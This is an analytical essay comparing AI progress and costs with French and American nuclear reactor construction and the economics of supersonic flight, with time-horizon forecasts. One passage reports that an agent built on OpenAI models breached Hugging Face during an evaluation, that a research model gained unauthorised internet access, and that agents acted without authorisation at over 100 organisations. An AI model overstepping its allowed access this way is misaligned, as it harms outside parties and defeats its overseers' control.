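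The test supports the link between training compute and horizon, but not the link between experiments and better algorithms. The historical data cannot establish the second link either, because other inputs, such as the number of researchers, grew over the same years.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

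Models have since exceeded the trend behind these dates. An updated calculation can start from the 16-hour time horizon that METR measured for an early Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, the horizon grew at nearly the same rate as OpenAI's research and training compute, so the two should take nearly the same time to double.

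| Growth in research and training compute | Horizon doubles every | Month-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, about the 2018–2025 trend | 7 months | mid-2028 |
| 2.5-fold a year, if investment grows 70 per cent a year | 9 months | end of 2028 |
| 1.49-fold a year, if spending stays constant | 21 months | 2032 |

These dates assume that compute growth changed in May 2026, but spending has kept rising since then. Even if growth slows sharply from 2027, month-long tasks will probably become feasible before the date in the last row. The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours is at the edge of METR's reliable range.

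Whitfill and colleagues leave the work of researchers, human or AI, out of their model because they assume that computing power limits algorithmic progress. In an appendix they add research labour as a second input. Algorithms can then keep improving when compute growth slows, as long as research labour keeps growing. If agents such as Claude supply much of that labour, a slowdown in spending would delay AI less than the table suggests.

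## Why nuclear power grew dearer and air travel stopped getting faster, and whether AI shares the causes

A technology can have patient investors and a guaranteed buyer and still become more expensive. Between 1971 and 1999 France built 58 nuclear reactors of one basic type. The national utility bought all of them, the government backed the programme throughout, and orders came in large batches, so the builders had ample opportunity to learn from experience. Yet later reactors cost more per unit of capacity than earlier ones.

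Unlike nuclear power, air travel became cheaper and carried far more people, but airliners still cruise at about the speed they reached in 1958. AI's unit costs could start to rise, as nuclear power's did, or its best models could stop improving because too few buyers would pay for better ones.

### France's rising reactor costs

*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) called the French programme a case of negative learning. The longer report it was based on, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009), shows how construction slowed as reactor designs got larger.

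| Construction dates | Size (megawatts) | Reactors built | Average construction time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1979 | 900 | 6 | 63 |
| 1974–1985 | 900 | 18 | 65 |
| 1976–1987 | 900 | 10 | 67 |
| 1977–1986 | 1,300 | 8 | 78 |
| 1979–1993 | 1,300 | 12 | 90 |
| 1984–1999 | 1,500 | 4 | 126 |

Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he estimated them from the programme's yearly construction spending. He assumed how spending on a single reactor rises and falls during construction, then calculated the average cost per kilowatt that would fit the yearly totals. In 1998 francs, the cost rose from about 4,200 per kilowatt in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. The last four reactors cost about 14,500 per kilowatt, roughly 3.5 times as much as the early ones. Other assumptions gave ratios between 3 and 4.2.

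Grubler mainly blames design changes. The utility ordered larger reactors to save money, but more complex sites, longer construction and new technical problems cost more than the larger size saved. French parts gradually replaced those of the original American design, and the last series of reactors had an entirely new French design, so its builders could reuse little of what they had learned. He thinks better safety features added little to the cost.

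Planners had also overestimated demand. In 1973 a government commission expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but the country used 430. With too many reactors on order, the industry stretched out construction after 1981 to preserve its skills.

Costs may have risen much less than Grubler thought. In 2012 the French state auditor published what the utility had actually spent. Using these figures, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, calculated that costs rose only about 1.5-fold between the first reactor and the last. They also found that costs fell as builders repeated similar reactors, and that reactors with better safety records cost more. A reactor 1 per cent larger cost 1.31 per cent more. If that is the cost of the whole reactor, a 1,300-megawatt reactor costs about 12 per cent more per kilowatt than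 a 900-megawatt one.

Grubler and two colleagues reject the auditor's figures, which they say leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. But adding €10 billion to the auditor's €73 billion raises the total by only 14 per cent. That could not turn a 1.5-fold rise into a 3.5-fold one unless nearly all of the missing money was spent on the last few reactors. Grubler's figures include interest, which grows with construction time and may explain part of the gap.

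### Whether reactor costs rise everywhere

Most of the early evidence for negative learning came from France and the United States. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers a much wider group of reactors. A summary of the same title from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the three worked, gives the total as 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all reactors built. Costs rose less in most countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

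Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the South Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. In every other country in the data, costs rose from the 1970s onwards. They also object to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in a night. At 8 per cent a year, interest adds about 23 per cent to the cost of a plant if the builder spends evenly over five years, and about 53 per cent over ten.

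China has since provided a second exception. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that China's construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since. Part of the saving came from replacing imported components with Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much, and a country can make that saving only once. Independently checked costs are scarce for China too, but construction times are harder to disguise. A Chinese reactor usually takes five or six years to build, and French and American builders need roughly twice as long.

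Koomey and colleagues are therefore right that costs rose in most countries, but the Asian programmes are reasonable evidence that they rose because of how countries build reactors, not because of the reactors themselves.

### What drove up American costs

Costs rose most in the United States. Using data from Lovering and colleagues, Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that they went from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Construction took 40 to 60 months in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200.

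*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 American plants and found that the cost per kilowatt rose about 2.15-fold each time total capacity doubled. Mixing designs could have hidden some learning, so the study also looked separately at the four most-repeated standard designs. Costs rose for all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

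One study divided the rise in construction costs for a common nuclear plant design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 categories. Costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the rise, and physical components and their installation accounted for the rest. Construction workers were unproductive for about three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools and materials or for another crew to leave.

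Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident. They attribute about 30 per cent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to changes in design and engineering practice, another 30 per cent to safety staff and inspections interrupting work on site, and the remaining 40 per cent to declining productivity that no regulation directly required. These shares depend on their judgement about what caused each change, and the building makes up only a few per cent of a plant's cost. Still, the results suggest that regulation was a major cause but not the only one.

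### Why small, standard products improve faster

These studies point to four causes. Crews assemble reactors on site as large projects, builders repeat each design only a few times, designs keep changing, and accidents bring stricter rules.

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) explains much the same pattern by how complex a technology's design is and how much builders must customise it. In Roberts's interview with them, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt judges complexity by whether changing one component forces changes in many others. A phone accepts a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. Solar panels are simple and look the same everywhere, while nuclear plants are complex and customised.

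Mass production also gives engineers more chances to improve a product. A solar panel has few parts, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and a factory can change a step and see the result quickly. The builder of a nuclear plant may have to wait years to try an improvement on the next one. Malhotra and Schmidt devised their scheme after the costs of these technologies were known, and Malhotra calls it a heuristic.

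*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) similarly separates "lumpy" technologies, which developers scale up by making each unit larger, from "granular" ones, which they scale up by making more small units. AI is both, because developers build more capable models with ever larger training runs but serve customers by copying a finished model onto many identical chips.

### How AI compares on size, repetition and design

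A chip factory is as large and complex as many power plants, but once built it makes millions of small chips, whereas each reactor is itself a large construction project.

Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles a reactor, because crews build them on site and must adapt them to local power supplies. But a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the buildings account for little of the cost. At the prices that Pilz and colleagues forecast for 2030, buildings cost about $0.7 billion a year per gigawatt over their lifetime, compared with $5.5 billion for hardware. If building costs rose 3.5-fold, as Grubler estimated for French reactors, the combined cost would rise by about a quarter. Hardware costs falling by 13 per cent a year would offset that increase in three years, and AI chips' performance per dollar has been improving much faster than that.

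Repetition favours AI even more. A developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing, and every copy is identical. Frontier training runs are more like reactors because they are few and expensive, and each differs from the last. But developers can practise on small models and use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss from the results. Nuclear engineers had no comparable way to predict cost. American demonstration reactors became cheaper in the 1950s and early 1960s, but Koomey and colleagues note that utilities could learn little from this about the cost of the much larger reactors of the 1970s.

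AI designs change constantly, which would be a bad sign in nuclear construction. Trained networks also fail Schmidt's test, because their parameters are too entangled for developers to change one part safely. But a reactor's customers get the same electricity whatever its design, so a more expensive reactor is worth building only if it is safer or costs less to run, whereas a more expensive AI model can usually do more. Once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, others find cheaper ways to provide it, while French utilities never managed to build their last series of reactors at the price of the first.

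Customisation is a greater concern when businesses adopt AI. Malhotra describes rooftop solar systems as partly customised, because installers have to fit standard panels to each roof. Similarly, a company has to connect a standard model to its own records, set permissions and decide who checks the results. This work could stay expensive long after the model becomes cheap.

### Accidents, pauses and new rules

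Rules imposed after an accident can raise the cost of a technology even if it otherwise improves quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. After a research model gained limited access to the internet in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

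OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a September pause that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts at 11 days. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had also found further weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

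The direct delay of 11 days was small, about 8 per cent of the roughly 130 days that a gain of five ECI points takes at the recent pace. By contrast, American reactors took at least 90 months longer to build in the late 1970s than in the 1960s.

Some new rules would have come without the breach. Tam, in *United States*, notes that a California law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents took effect in January 2026, six months before the breach. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Congress had passed none of the proposed federal safety requirements by late November.

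The bill most closely tied to the breach is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million the year before. It might not have covered the July breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the model was not yet on sale.

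Anthropic's proposal sets a much higher bar for government action. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company's draft would let the Department of Commerce ask a judge to halt a model only if there were a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. Other bills were still being developed in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the outline of one on the 19th.

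The congressional elections that month made new laws more likely. Democrats won both chambers, and many of them have promised to investigate technology companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A Republican president can still veto their bills. Voters also approved more than 40 state and local measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). These measures could affect costs sooner than rules about models, because data centres are the part of AI that developers have to build on site.

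None of these laws or bills yet resembles the rules that made reactors so expensive. New nuclear requirements often arrived during construction, forcing engineers to redesign plants and crews to redo finished work. An AI developer can usually correct a fault once and send the correction to every copy of the model. But identical copies also share faults, so a shutdown order could stop a company's main product everywhere at once, whereas a fault in one reactor usually leaves most of the others running.

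The small amount of harm AI has done so far does not guarantee light rules. The Three Mile Island accident caused no confirmed deaths, yet nuclear construction workers installed steel and concrete much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979. Koomey and colleagues caution against blaming the accident for all of the industry's troubles, since 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before it. The industry's costs were already rising, which made stricter rules harder to absorb. AI could absorb more regulation because its costs are falling.

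### Why faster flight did not pay

Airliners stopped getting faster mainly because of the economics of speed. At a given altitude, the drag on an aircraft rises with the square of its speed, because it meets more air each second and pushes that air aside faster. Power is force times speed, so the power needed to overcome drag is

P = ½ρCAv³

Here ρ is the density of the air, A the aircraft's reference area, C a number that depends on its shape, and v its speed. Doubling the speed takes eight times the power. The flight then lasts half as long, so it uses four times the energy. The table applies this to a seven-hour flight.

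| Speed | Power | Energy per trip | Flight time | Time saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 hours | |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 1.75 hours | 1.75 hours |

Each doubling of an aircraft's speed costs more than the last and saves less time. Faster flight also doesn't reduce the time spent getting to the airport and waiting there, so if a journey takes 12 hours, seven of them in the air, the first doubling shortens it by only 29 per cent.

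Aircraft can avoid some of the extra drag by flying higher, where the air is thinner. But near the speed of sound, shock waves form and add a new kind of drag. Concorde, the British and French airliner that flew at about twice the speed of sound, produced roughly 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, while a Boeing 747 produces about 17. Concorde used around three times as much fuel per seat as the 747.

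Few passengers would pay for supersonic flight. If a supersonic ticket costs $3,500 more and saves 3.5 hours, it makes sense only for someone who values an hour at $1,000 or more. The market shrank further in 1973, when the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, which retired in 2003. Meanwhile, the industry competed on price, and the number of air passengers rose more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019.

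### Whether frontier models resemble Concorde

The rising cost of frontier AI looks like a steeper version of the problem with faster air travel. Doubling an aircraft's speed takes four times the energy per trip, while halving a language model's reducible error takes 50 to 90 times as much computation. Some of the most expensive models, such as GPT-5 Pro, have also had few customers, as Concorde did.

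But AI developers can offset rising requirements much faster than aircraft makers could. At recent rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, a given training result becomes about 4.5 times cheaper each year. That would offset the cost of a 50- to 90-fold increase in computation in about three years. If aircraft had become 1.5 per cent more efficient a year, the rate Smil gives for steam turbogenerators, they would have needed 93 years to offset the fourfold increase in energy use from doubling their speed.

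This advantage lasts only as long as chips and algorithms keep improving quickly. If their combined gains slowed to 10 per cent a year, they would take 41 years to offset a 50-fold increase. Developers might then, like airlines, sell much the same capability to more people at lower prices.

The benefits of faster aircraft and better AI models also differ. A faster aircraft mostly shortens trips that people already make, and it can save at most the flight time. Better models also add little for some work, such as routine translation, but they can do tasks that no earlier model could. AI would resemble Concorde much more closely if new models stopped making new kinds of work possible, because buyers would then be paying only for improvements to answers that were already good enough.

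### Hall's claim about energy

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, suggests a common reason for both failures in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He compared mid-twentieth-century predictions about technology with what happened, and found that the more energy a predicted technology needed, the less likely it was to arrive. Flying cars and cheap space travel never came, though portable telephones and powerful computers did. Hall attributes this largely to regulation and to cultural opposition to energy use that emerged around the 1970s, when energy use per person stopped growing in the United States.

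The pattern is suggestive, but Hall chose and scored the predictions himself. Technologies that use a lot of energy also tend to be large and dangerous, and their builders get few chances to repeat a design, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of energy use from the effects of these other traits. The nuclear evidence only partly supports his emphasis on regulation. Grubler thought safety rules had little to do with rising French costs, and Eash-Gates and colleagues traced much of the American increase to poorly organised construction.

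Computing met Hall's standard for an ideal technology because smaller transistors needed less energy. AI has moved away from that ideal, though its energy use per person is still modest. The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 120 kilowatt-hours per person worldwide. The engine of a four-seat light aircraft can deliver that much energy in about an hour.

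AI's growth matters more than its present size, because four more doublings would raise the figure to about 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, more than the average European uses at home. If Hall is right, AI will meet increasing resistance as it approaches that level. Developers will then have to rely more on better algorithms, which can improve a model without using more power.
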